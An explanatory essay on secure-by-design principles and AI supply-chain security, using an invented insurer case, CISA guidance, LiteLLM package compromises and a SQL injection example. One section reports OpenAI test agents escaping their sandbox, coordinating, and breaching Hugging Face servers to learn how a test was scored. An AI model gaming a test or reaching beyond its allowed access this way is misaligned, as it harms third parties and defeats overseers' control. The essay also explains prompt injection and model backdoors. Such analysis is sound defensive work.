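# Secure by Design for Software and AI, and the Case for Baseline Security Requirements in the Supply Chain

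## What secure by design means, and who makes up an AI supply chain

Secure by design is the computer security principle that the people who build a technology should remove or contain its weaknesses while designing and developing it, so that the customer does not have to. The older and still common practice is to ship a product first and fix security holes as people find them. Versions of the principle go back to the 1970s. In 2023 a group of governments began urging the whole software industry to adopt it, and later that year they extended it to artificial intelligence.

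Several organisations usually contribute to an AI system. One trains the model, another adapts it, a third supplies the computers, and a fourth offers the result to its customers. The AI supply chain is all the parties whose data, models, code or services go into such a system. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about which security measures each party owes the others, and about whether the law should require any of these measures.

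### Secure by design and secure by default

The definitions that governments now use come mostly from *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the United States' civilian cyber defence agency. Nine other agencies from the United States and six other countries also signed it. The agencies call a product secure by design when its makers have built it in a way that "reasonably protects against malicious cyber actors" who want access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. They say "reasonably" because they expect such products to still have vulnerabilities. They argue that a large share of vulnerabilities come from a small number of root causes, and that a manufacturer who removes a root cause removes all the flaws that would have followed from it.

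SQL injection is an example. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A carelessly written website builds its database command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL in place of a surname can get the database to execute it, and can then read or change records. The developer can repair each vulnerable form as someone reports it, or use parameterised queries throughout the product. These send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, and the database never executes the text. A vulnerability class is a family of flaws that share a root cause and that one design change can prevent. In an enlarged edition of October 2023, available as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Overview*, the agencies complain that many manufacturers still fix input flaws one at a time, and attackers then find a path through the code that the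 fix does not cover.

A product is secure by default if it is safe as delivered, with its protections switched on at no extra cost or effort. The agencies treat this as one form of secure by design, though a product can meet other secure by design goals without it. A database program, for instance, may be free of injection flaws and still ship with the password "admin". The agencies say an administrator should have to set a strong password during installation. Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, should be on for administrators unless they turn it off. Customers should not pay more for the logs that would let them notice a break-in. The agencies compare these protections to seatbelts, which come with every new car.

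Most security today comes later, and customers do much of the work:

- A patch is a repair that the manufacturer issues after someone has found a flaw. Each customer must install it, at its own expense, and stays exposed until it does.
- Monitoring means watching a running system for signs of intrusion, which takes further products and people to operate them.
- A hardening guide is a list of settings that the customer should change to make a product safe.

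CISA and its partner agencies criticize hardening guides most strongly. These guides tell customers how to secure a product, but customers often do not know that a guide exists or lack the expertise to follow it, and some guides do not work even when followed correctly. Attackers can also read a guide as a list of the product's insecure features. The agencies proposed a "loosening guide" instead. The product arrives locked down, and the guide explains the risk the customer takes on by opening each part of it. Patches and monitoring are still necessary, and the agencies ask manufacturers to make updates easy and to produce good logs. But they object to products that are safe only if customers patch and monitor them promptly and well.

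### From 1975 to the three principles of 2023

Much of the engineering behind these definitions is old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) collected eight design principles for protecting data on shared computers. Two of them matter throughout the debate over AI.

Least privilege means giving each user and program only the access its task requires. In a hospital example from the 2023 guidance, a doctor can view all patient records, while a scheduler sees only what is needed to book appointments. Someone who steals the scheduler's password would then get appointment information but no medical histories.

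Fail-safe defaults mean that a system should refuse access unless someone has expressly granted it, so that an oversight blocks access instead of allowing it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which nobody can enter from the street and which people inside may use only in an emergency.

Three CISA staff members, writing a week after the April 2023 document appeared, agreed with critics that the idea was not new, and noted that other industries know it as "product quality" or "safety engineering". To explain why software had not adopted it they listed customers' appetite for new features, unvetted third-party components and the demand that new versions keep working with old ones, with economic incentives running through all of these. What the guidance added was a message for company executives, in the form of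 three principles. CISA and 17 partners expanded on them in October 2023:

- **Take ownership of customer security outcomes.** A manufacturer should judge itself by whether its customers get hacked, and not by how much it spends on security. After a break-in, some manufacturers point out that the customer had failed to enable a certain feature. The agencies want them to say whether the feature would have stopped the attack and, if so, to consider switching it on for everyone at no charge.
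- **Embrace radical transparency and accountability.** Manufacturers should publish complete records of their vulnerabilities, along with figures such as the share of customers who use multi-factor authentication. They should also describe how they develop their software, which few of them do.
- **Lead from the top.** Senior executives decide what gets money and when a product ships, so they have to treat security as a business goal. The CISA staff members wrote that "executive buy-in" for a plan drawn up lower down is not enough.

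Two kinds of document, both often discussed in debates about AI, put the second principle into practice. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software; an AI version also lists models and datasets. Buyers can use an SBOM to check whether a product contains a component with a known flaw. An attestation is a supplier's signed statement that it followed stated security practices, which buyers can use to hold the supplier accountable.

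The guidance was voluntary, although Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) reported that observers saw it as a step towards making manufacturers liable for flaws. David Wheeler of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, observed that the guidance was really aimed at large manufacturers, that volunteers who give their code away might find parts of it impractical, and that some points fit only finished products, not components used in other products. The last point matters for AI, where much of the trade is in components. The agencies nonetheless wrote in October 2023 that the three principles apply to all AI systems, though they allowed that some of the practices "may need modification".

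### How an AI system differs from ordinary software

AI here means machine learning. The *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners issued in November 2023, concern software that finds patterns in data without a human having programmed the rules. A programmer can read the rules of an ordinary program, but no single line of code makes a machine learning model reject an insurance claim. That behaviour comes from the training data, so the data is as much a part of the product as the code, and as good a place to attack it.

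Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change how the resulting model behaves. For instance, an attacker could add examples that teach a model to approve any claim containing a certain phrase while handling every other claim normally.

NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that agencies of eight countries issued together in March 2026, says that poisoning is hard to detect because datasets are large and complex, and harder still when the data was already bad at its source. The usual integrity check is little help in that case. A buyer can compare a file's digital fingerprint with the one its publisher posted, and a match shows that nobody altered the file on the way, but not what happened to the data before publication.

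Training produces a file of numbers, called the model weights, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the file can run the model, so some companies keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Theft of the original weights is then no longer a concern, but tampering is. The joint guidance of 2026 describes hidden triggers that an attacker can build into a model, and malicious code hidden among the weights, where antivirus software may not look. An attacker can also sometimes recover parts of a model's training data by questioning the model in the right way. A company that further trains an open-weight model on its own confidential records may therefore need to protect the resulting weights.

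The difference that has caused security engineers the most trouble is in how large language models, the kind behind chatbots, handle instructions and data. A developer who builds on one writes instructions ("summarise this letter"), adds the material to work on, and sends both to the model as a single stretch of text, the prompt. This is dangerous because the model does not distinguish instructions from data, as David C, a technical director at the British NCSC, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far.

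Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type this text directly or plant it in something the model will read later. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve an interview.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection. Parameterised queries fix SQL injection by making the database keep commands separate from data, but a language model has no such separation to enforce. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection as completely.

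The UK government cited data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among its reasons for writing a separate *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). But an AI system is mostly ordinary computing, with servers, software libraries, accounts and passwords. The 2026 guidance describes most risks to AI hardware and infrastructure as familiar and recommends the familiar precautions. People therefore still disagree about how much of AI security is new, and their answers shape which new rules they want.

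### The parties in the chain: an invented example

Three roles recur in laws and codes. A developer creates or adapts an AI model or system; the nearest term in the European Union's AI Act is "provider". A deployer uses an AI model or system in its own operations; the British code calls a deployer the "System Operator". A data custodian controls access to, and the integrity of, the data an AI system is built on or uses. One organisation can hold several of these roles at once.

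The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A mid-sized insurer wants an AI assistant for its claims department. The assistant reads customers' emails, looks up their policies and past claims, drafts replies and updates the status of each claim. The insurer has no machine-learning staff, so it hires a contractor. The contractor downloads an open-weight language model from a public hub, a website where anyone can post models. The contractor then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it does one job well. The examples are several years of the insurer's claims files.

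| Party | What it contributes | What it hands on, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Trains a general language model, largely on text from the web | The weights and the files needed to load them, to the hub |
| Public hub | Stores and lists the model among many others | A copy of those files, to the contractor |
| Contractor | Fine-tunes the model and writes its standing instructions | The adapted weights, the instructions and some connecting code, to the insurer |
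| Cloud provider | Runs the model on its own machines | A working service, to the insurer |
| Insurer | Supplies the claims files for fine-tuning; connects the service to its mailbox and claims database | Replies and claim decisions, to customers |
| Customers | Write to the insurer | Emails and attachments, which go into the model's input |

The model maker and the contractor are both developers here, because adapting a model counts as well as creating one. The insurer is the deployer and also the data custodian for its claims records. The web text used to train the original model had other custodians, whom the insurer could not identify. Every file passed through the hub, but it fits none of the three roles neatly because it built nothing and deploys nothing.

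The contractor downloads more than the model's weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how a model's page on a hub may include code that runs as soon as somebody loads the model. The page may also include a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and a tampered tokenizer can change how the model receives a dangerous string. An adapter, a small add-on file, can alter a model's behaviour without changing the original weights.

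Problems of this sort spread down real supply chains. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) tracked 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged on Hugging Face, the largest hub, which holds more than two million models. The scanner had flagged one of them, a small model that classifies text by mood, because its file format can run hidden code when the model is loaded. People had downloaded this model more than 655,000 times, and 82 applications on the hub were running it. Developers had also fine-tuned 24 other models from it, some of which kept the unsafe format. Across all the flagged models, the researchers counted 419 fine-tuned descendants and over 1,200 deployed applications.

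These figures may overstate the danger, because a flagged file can do harm only when someone loads it without protection. They may also miss some of it, because the researchers could search only public code and trace only the descendants whose makers had labelled them as such. A private system like the insurer's would not appear in their data.

The insurer's assistant can also be attacked through its inputs, since anyone with an email address can send text to the model. How much harm an injected instruction could do depends largely on whether the insurer has applied least privilege. If the assistant can read and change every record in the claims database, it has more access than it needs, and a stranger could try to exploit that access by sending an email. Systems that act on their own in this way are called AI agents. In May, CISA (2026) and agencies from four other countries published advice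 on adopting them. The risks they listed include "accountability gaps" and privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains more access than anyone meant to grant.

The insurer is poorly placed to judge any of this. According to the 2023 guidelines on AI, in a passage quoted by SC Media, users "do not typically have sufficient visibility and/or expertise" to assess the risks of the systems they use. In the guidelines, "users" includes companies that build on someone else's AI component. The insurer never dealt with the model maker. The contractor may have finished its job and left, and the cloud provider runs whatever its customer gives it.

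### Four views on who should do what

Most proposals for dealing with this involve some baseline requirement, a minimum security measure expected of every actor in a given role. For example, a baseline requirement for manufacturers is that no product ships with a shared default password. The proposals differ on who should have to meet these requirements, how uniform they should be, and what should happen to those who ignore them. Four views dominate the debate, and some people hold more than one.

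- Software producers should carry most of the burden, because a producer can remove a weakness once for all its customers.
- Every role in the AI supply chain should have its own written list of minimum duties, because no single producer controls a system that many parties assemble.
- The baseline should be law, with penalties, because the suppliers who most need to improve are the least likely to do so voluntarily.
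- Buyers should ask for assurance in proportion to their own risks and build on existing security practice, because uniform requirements cost a great deal and can end up as paperwork.

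## How unclear responsibility leaves AI systems exposed

Supporters of all four views accept that security work can go undone because each company in a supply chain expects another to do it. A company that receives a model, dataset or piece of software can rarely see how the supplier made it, so it trusts that someone earlier in the chain has checked it. The supplier cannot see how its customers will use the product, so it leaves some of the checking to them. Both companies may be acting sensibly even when nobody does the check.

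### What the insurer and its suppliers may assume

In the invented case of the insurer and its claims assistant, at least seven things change hands on this kind of trust.

| What changes hands | What the giver may assume | What the receiver may assume |
|---|---|---|
| Model file, from the hub to the contractor | The contractor will scan the file before loading it | The hub has scanned it, or earlier users would have complained |
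| Training data, from the insurer to the contractor | The contractor will take out personal details it does not need | The insurer has already cleaned the files |
| Software packages, from their maintainers to the contractor | Users will test a new version before they rely on it | A popular package is safe, and so are the other packages it brings with it |
| Access permissions, from the insurer to the contractor | The contractor will ask only for the access the assistant needs | The insurer has worked out how much access is safe |
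| Logs, from the cloud provider to the insurer | The insurer keeps its own record of what the assistant does to claims | The provider's logs cover everything the service does |
| Responsibility for updates, from the contractor to the insurer | The insurer will look after the system once the contract ends | The cloud provider keeps the whole service up to date |
| Incident reports, from the hub to the contractor | The contractor will warn its own clients | If nobody has sent a warning, nothing is wrong |

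Excess permissions often start as a shortcut. Suppose the assistant keeps failing during the first week because its account cannot read part of the claims database. Someone at the insurer gives the account full access so a demonstration can go ahead, intending to narrow it later. The account now works, so the contractor has no reason to complain. The cloud provider guards its machines against intruders, but the assistant's account counts as a legitimate user even if it misuses the claims data.

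Each party can truthfully say that it keeps logs. The cloud provider records who logged in, the mail system records each incoming message, and the database records each changed claim. To investigate a prompt injection, the insurer would need to know which email was in the model's input when the assistant changed a particular claim. That record exists only if someone asked for it while building the system.

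Logs can also leak access keys. LiteLLM is a company whose open-source software connects applications to language models from many suppliers. In March 2026, it disclosed that the software could copy a customer's access keys into its logs in plain text when the customer had set up a certain kind of safety filter. Anyone allowed to read the monitoring data could then read the keys.

Updates and incident reports depend on parties staying in touch. Suppose the hub withdraws the insurer's model because a researcher has found a hidden trigger in it. The hub does not know that the insurer uses the model. The contractor does, but it finished the project months ago and may not be watching for notices about the model. The cloud provider is still running the model and does not know where it came from.

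The original training data is the hardest to vouch for. The contractor can ask the insurer about the claims files, but it can ask only the model maker about the original model's web text, and the model maker may have no record of where each part came from.

### Files that run code when someone opens them

Nguyen, Le and Babar tracked Hugging Face models whose files were flagged as possibly unsafe to load. These make up less than 1 per cent of the models on the site, and a flag does not prove that anyone meant harm. But the small share should give little reassurance to a contractor who picks a popular model or one adapted from it.

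Three parties could deal with the problem. The model's maker could publish the weights in a format that stores numbers and cannot hold code. The hub could refuse unsafe formats, though it would have to turn away models that people already use. The contractor could open the file on an isolated machine first. Since any one of them could prevent most of the harm, each has some reason to leave the job to the other two. Even after a scanner flags a model, someone still has to remove it, convert it or tell the people who have built on it.

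Datasets can carry code too, and the hub may be the first to run it. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs the largest hub, reported that a malicious dataset had run code on one of its servers while the server was processing the dataset (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets, and it closed the paths that the dataset had used.

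Responsibility was much clearer here than for a downloaded model. Hugging Face chose to process strangers' files on its own machines, and only it could make that processing safe. Its customers could do little except change their access tokens afterwards, as the company recommended. At the time, Hugging Face did not know whose AI system had carried out the attack.

### Two attacks on LiteLLM in one year

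LiteLLM lets a program call more than a hundred language models through one interface. An insurer's contractor might well use it for the connecting code. Machines that run it tend to hold keys to accounts with AI companies and cloud providers, which makes it attractive to thieves. In March 2026 and again in October, attackers got malicious versions onto the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages.

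The March attack on LiteLLM started with Trivy, a security scanner that developers run on their own software to look for known flaws. According to *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, by the security company Snyk, attackers changed the labels that identify Trivy's versions on 19 March so that the labels pointed to a malicious release. Five days later, LiteLLM's automated build system fetched Trivy without specifying a version and ran it to check LiteLLM's own product. The malicious scanner stole the token, a kind of password for programs, that LiteLLM used to publish its software on PyPI.

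The attackers then published versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials from the machines that installed them. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malicious versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, during which PyPI served more than 119,000 downloads of them. The first user reported the problem after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI's staff took another 1 hour and 12 minutes to block the files.

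Whether a machine received the malicious version of LiteLLM depended largely on whether the developer had pinned the package, which means naming the exact version to install instead of letting the installer fetch the newest one each time. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 260,000 over the period of the attack. PyPI's staff compared the malicious downloads with that normal traffic and estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of installations were unpinned.

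Download counts are a poor guide to the number of victims because automated systems may fetch the same package many times a day. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines. Thieves have not necessarily used the exposed credentials.

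Several parties could have stopped the March attack or made it smaller:

- Trivy's maintainers could have kept the attackers from changing its version labels.
- LiteLLM could have pinned the scanner to a fixed copy. It could also have published through a system that PyPI already offered, which replaces the long-lived token with one that expires quickly. It adopted that system afterwards.
- The people who installed LiteLLM could have used a lock file, which records a digital fingerprint for every package and rejects anything that does not match.
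- PyPI could have examined new releases sooner. But its users create 700 to 800 new projects every day, and it relies heavily on outside researchers and volunteers to report malware. The report ends with an appeal for sponsors.

PyPI also recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any release less than, say, three days old. A three-day wait would have kept the March versions off a developer's machine, because PyPI removed them within hours. But somebody must still find the malware during the wait. In March, PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users, and if most people wait, detection falls to researchers and to users who do not. A cooldown also delays fixes, so PyPI advises developers to let urgent security updates through. The insurer's contractor would have to decide which updates are urgent, and after the contract ends there may be nobody to make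 that decision.

The number of suppliers also matters. In May, attackers placed malicious code in more than 170 packages in another index and in two on PyPI. One of the two PyPI packages was the French company Mistral AI's package for calling its models. LiteLLM escaped that attack because it had never used the package and sent its requests directly to Mistral.

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system. Its *Security Update* (2026) lists isolated environments and stronger security checks among the changes. On 21 October, the new system built, signed and published another malicious version.

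Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that in May LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool that ran AI agents. The company noticed and took the file down but did not cancel the key. In October an attacker used the key to get into the tool and from there took control of all LiteLLM's code repositories. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced the attacker's route through three stolen access tokens to the malicious release.

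The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. LiteLLM said the attack did not affect customers on its private enterprise release.

LiteLLM was clearly responsible for cancelling the key, since only it could do so. Removing a file does not make the key in it secret again, because anyone may have copied it in the meantime. LiteLLM's users could not have known that the key was still active. PyPI recommends checking whether a release came through a project's usual publishing system, but this check would not have exposed the malicious release in October, which came through that system.

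### A test at OpenAI that led to a break-in at Hugging Face

The intruder that Hugging Face described on 16 July was a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI measures how well its models can attack computer systems before it decides what safeguards they need. For one such test, ExploitGym, it gave the agents programs to break into and tested them without some of the protections that its public products have, to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access.

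The isolation failed on a large scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

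The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Some of its tasks were impossible because they depended on flaws that the test's makers wrongly believed were exploitable. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. The test was itself a third-party component. Its makers had not intended any tasks to be impossible, and OpenAI had not removed the impossible ones before it ran persistent models on them.

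OpenAI had at least three warnings before the break-in:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and saw agents reach the internet when they should not have.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to the test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took its headline from this kind of missed signal.
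- **5 July.** After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to the shared service. They took it offline, rebuilt it and reported a flaw to the company that makes it. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

The people who handled the 5 July alarm closed a security hole, which was reasonable given the facts they had, but they did not have the observation from May. According to OpenAI, the significance of the communication between agents was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". One team had seen models behaving strangely and another had seen a compromised server, but nobody had connected the two.

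Before the incident, OpenAI had systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it used them mostly on models that help its staff write code, and much less on research work. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI expanded that monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so the claim is weaker evidence than a successful detection would have been.

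Hugging Face found the intrusion first. OpenAI's agents were inside its systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about separate activity by its agents inside its own research systems. While investigating that alert, it connected the two incidents on 20 July and told Hugging Face, then announced its involvement a day later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

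OpenAI informed Hugging Face the same day it made the connection. A duty to notify victims promptly would have made little difference by itself, because the delay came from OpenAI not making the connection sooner.

In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it would keep notifying the services' owners. In its first announcement, a week earlier, OpenAI had described the test environment as "highly isolated" and had not mentioned the warnings of May, June and early July, which the public learned about from the August reports.

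Hugging Face found another gap when it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. Their safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish studying an attack from planning one, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. The suppliers had built the filters to prevent harm, but nobody had arranged in advance for a victim to get past them. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access through a programme for trusted security users.

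OpenAI had the best chance of preventing this, but others could have made it harder for the agents. The agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed in a public dataset. They also took over an application that a customer of another cloud company had left accessible without a login. Hugging Face's dataset processing had flaws, and the shared service that OpenAI ran had flaws its maker did not know about.

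OpenAI built the models, chose the test and ran it on its own network. As both developer and deployer, it was clearly the company responsible for containing the test. Inside OpenAI, it seems to have been less clear who had to connect the warnings and who could stop the test. Its planned changes suggest this, because they would define which teams must help respond to misbehaving models and who decides on pausing work, isolating systems and telling affected parties. When its monitors raise a serious alarm, staff should now pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

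This reading rests mostly on OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and took no payment, but accepted free use of its models for their analysis. They had agreed to examine the agents' behaviour, but not how OpenAI had handled the incident. No outsider has yet published an explanation of why staff let the test continue on 27 June.

### Duties nobody held and duties somebody neglected

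A written list of duties would have helped most in the cases where it was unclear before the attack who had to act. Nobody clearly had the job of following up a scanner's warning about a model that thousands of people had already copied. Nor was anyone clearly responsible for examining a new release of a popular package in its first two hours, when the maintainers are unaware of the release and users assume someone else is checking it. At OpenAI, it was unclear who should decide whether a model's odd behaviour was serious enough to stop a test.

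Other failures were due to neglect. Everyone would have agreed that LiteLLM had to cancel its exposed key, that account holders should keep their credentials off public websites, and that the owner of an application should protect it with a login. Restating these duties would change little unless someone also checked whether people had carried them out, or penalized those who hadn't.

The March attack on LiteLLM had elements of both. LiteLLM was responsible for its own build system, and pinning the tools used there is ordinary good practice. It is harder to say what each user who downloaded the package owed to the customers whose credentials were on the same machine. If the insurer's contractor had installed LiteLLM that afternoon, the attackers might have taken the password to the claims database. The insurer could have blamed the contractor for not pinning the package, the contractor could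 have blamed LiteLLM, and LiteLLM could have blamed Trivy.

Suppliers of widely used products wrote most of these reports after attacks they could hardly have hidden. A mid-sized insurer that finds that an account has excessive permissions or that a log is missing has much less reason to publish anything. The documented cases are therefore likely to understate how often deployers are at fault.

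## The case for making software producers carry the burden

The best-known advocates of making producers carry most of the burden ran the secure-by-design campaign at CISA. They argue that a producer can remove a flaw once for all its customers. Jen Easterly directed the agency until January 2025, and Bob Lord, Lauren Zabierek and Jack Cable were her senior advisers on the campaign. In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, Easterly wrote that "we don't have a cybersecurity problem; we have a software quality problem". She objected to blaming users for failing to apply updates when nobody had asked whether the design was at fault. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) place responsibility with "those best positioned to prevent harm", by which they mean software makers. They accept telling customers to patch faster and follow hardening guides, but object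 that this advice leaves customers to bear the consequences of defects they did not create.

### Why the market rewards insecure software

Easterly concedes that safer software is neither easy nor cheap to make. Producers would still pay for it if customers rewarded them, but customers mostly do not. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, explained why in his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, which blamed insecurity at least as much on bad incentives as on bad technology.

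Anderson's argument starts from the claim that buyers cannot tell secure software from insecure software. He borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer with an even chance of getting either would pay $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so the good cars leave the market, buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, suppose the insurer is choosing between two claims programs, and the maker of one has spent a year removing flaws. Both brochures describe the product as secure. The insurer cannot tell the difference, so it picks the cheaper program or the one with more features, and the careful producer never recovers the cost of that year.

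Software is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy, it often becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and customers who have built their work around one product find it expensive to switch. A company that gets ahead in such a market tends to stay ahead, so Anderson thought it rational to ship early and fix the product in later versions. The maker of an operating system also has to attract outside programmers to write applications for it. Strict access controls make those programmers' work harder, so the maker benefits from leaving the controls out until it has won the market.

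After a break-in, the software customer pays for the investigation and its own clients lose their data, while the producer's licence usually disclaims liability. Anderson's evidence that liability affects security came from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, and meeting it was nearly impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered waves of fraud. American banks spent less on security and lost less, because they had to pay for fraud on machines they could fix.

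The cash machine comparison covers only one industry under two sets of rules, and the countries differed in other ways too. The argument also applies less well to some software. A large bank can hire testers and write security terms into its contracts, and a company that runs its own software as a cloud service bears more of the losses from a breach than one that sells copies. But the reasoning still seems right for an ordinary buyer of an ordinary product. If producers neglect security because it is profitable to do so, CISA's campaign asking them to stop will not do much unless something also makes neglect less profitable.

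### How one design change removes a class of flaws

Anderson also used arithmetic to show why attackers have the advantage when defenders look for flaws one at a time. In a version with round numbers, a large product contains a million flaws, each so obscure that a tester would need a billion hours, on average, to find that particular one. Any tester will then find some flaw about every 1,000 hours. An attacker who works for 1,000 hours finds one. A defender who works for ten million hours finds about 10,000, or 1 per cent of the total, so there is only about a 1 per cent chance that the attacker's flaw is among them.

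The calculation assumes that people find flaws at random, which is not quite true because people with similar tools tend to look in similar places. It still explains why advocates of secure by design care so much about vulnerability classes. A producer that removes a root cause does not have to find each flaw that results from it.

With SQL injection, the change can be as small as this. Both lines look up claims by a surname that a visitor has typed into a form:

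```python
# Before: the visitor's text becomes part of the command
db.execute("SELECT * FROM claims WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'")

# After: the command and the visitor's text travel separately
db.execute("SELECT * FROM claims WHERE surname = ?", (surname,))
```

If a visitor types `x' OR '1'='1` as a surname, the older line produces a command to return every claim where the surname is x or 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns the whole table. With the newer line, the database searches for the literal surname `x' OR '1'='1` and finds no match.

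Rewriting one line repairs only one form. To remove the whole class of flaw, the producer sets its build tools to reject every database call written in the older style, so that programmers cannot reintroduce it later. Some cases need separate treatment. For instance, the question-mark placeholder can stand for a value but not a column name, so a page that lets visitors choose how to sort a table needs a fixed list of permitted choices.

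Memory safety works on the same principle, with the programming language doing the enforcing. A running program constantly borrows pieces of the computer's memory and gives them back. In the older languages C and C++, the programmer has to keep track of this by hand. A common mistake is to go on using a piece of memory after giving it back, when it may already hold something else, possibly something an attacker has put there. C accepts the mistake:

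```c
char *name = strdup("Ada");
free(name);      /* gives the memory back */
puts(name);      /* compiles, and prints whatever is there now */
```

Rust, a newer language, does not:

```rust
let name = String::from("Ada");
drop(name);            // gives the memory back
println!("{name}");    // the compiler stops here with an error
```

A Rust programmer cannot ship this mistake by accident, because the program will not compile. Programmers sometimes need to switch off some of Rust's checks, but they do so in marked sections, so reviewers know where to look.

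The obstacle is old code, because an established product may have millions of lines of C, and rewriting them costs money and introduces new errors. Zabierek and Lord note that *Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit*, the article that taught a generation of hackers to exploit memory errors, turned 30 in November 2026. Easterly points out that ten of the 13 defects that the research organisation MITRE called "unforgivable" in 2007 were still on its 2024 list of the most dangerous weaknesses. Removing classes of defects also leaves problems that no programming language can fix, such as LiteLLM's failure to cancel its exposed key and the insurer's not knowing that its assistant had too much access.

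### The comparison with car safety

Easterly often compares software to American cars in the 1960s, writing that software is still in its "before seat belts" era. People blamed crashes on bad drivers until Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) drew attention to the design of the cars. Manufacturers later fitted seat belts, stronger frames and crumple zones, which saved more lives than responding to accidents had.

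The comparison between cars and software is fair on the main point, which is that blaming the user hid a design problem in both industries. A driver cannot add a crumple zone to a finished car, just as the insurer cannot rewrite its database program.

The comparison with car safety is weaker in other respects. Attackers study each defence and look for a way round it, so a software protection can stop working in a way that a seat belt does not. Police forces count road deaths, which gave car safety reformers figures that nobody has for software break-ins. A car also comes from one manufacturer that chose and paid for its parts, while a software product usually contains components that strangers gave away. But a flaw in popular software exposes every copy on the same day, whereas a bad brake design kills people a few at a time, so a software producer's choices matter more than a carmaker's.

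The history also differs from the lesson Easterly draws. She credits public demand for safer cars and hopes software customers will make the same demand. But carmakers acted under legal compulsion. Congress passed a safety law in 1966, and federal rules required seat belts in new cars from 1968. Drivers later acquired a duty as well. Many people left the belts unfastened, and in 1984 New York became the first state to require people to wear them.

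### The pledge of 2024 and what became of the campaign

CISA had no power to compel software companies, so in May 2024 it asked them for a promise. Companies that signed its Secure by Design Pledge undertook to show measurable progress within a year towards seven goals:

1. Get more customers to use multi-factor authentication.
2. Reduce the use of default passwords across their products.
3. Make at least one vulnerability class significantly rarer in their products.
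4. Get more customers to install security patches.
5. Publish a policy that allows outsiders to test the products and report flaws without fear of being sued.
6. Issue prompt and accurate public records of vulnerabilities, including the root cause of each.
7. Make it easier for customers to collect evidence of a break-in.

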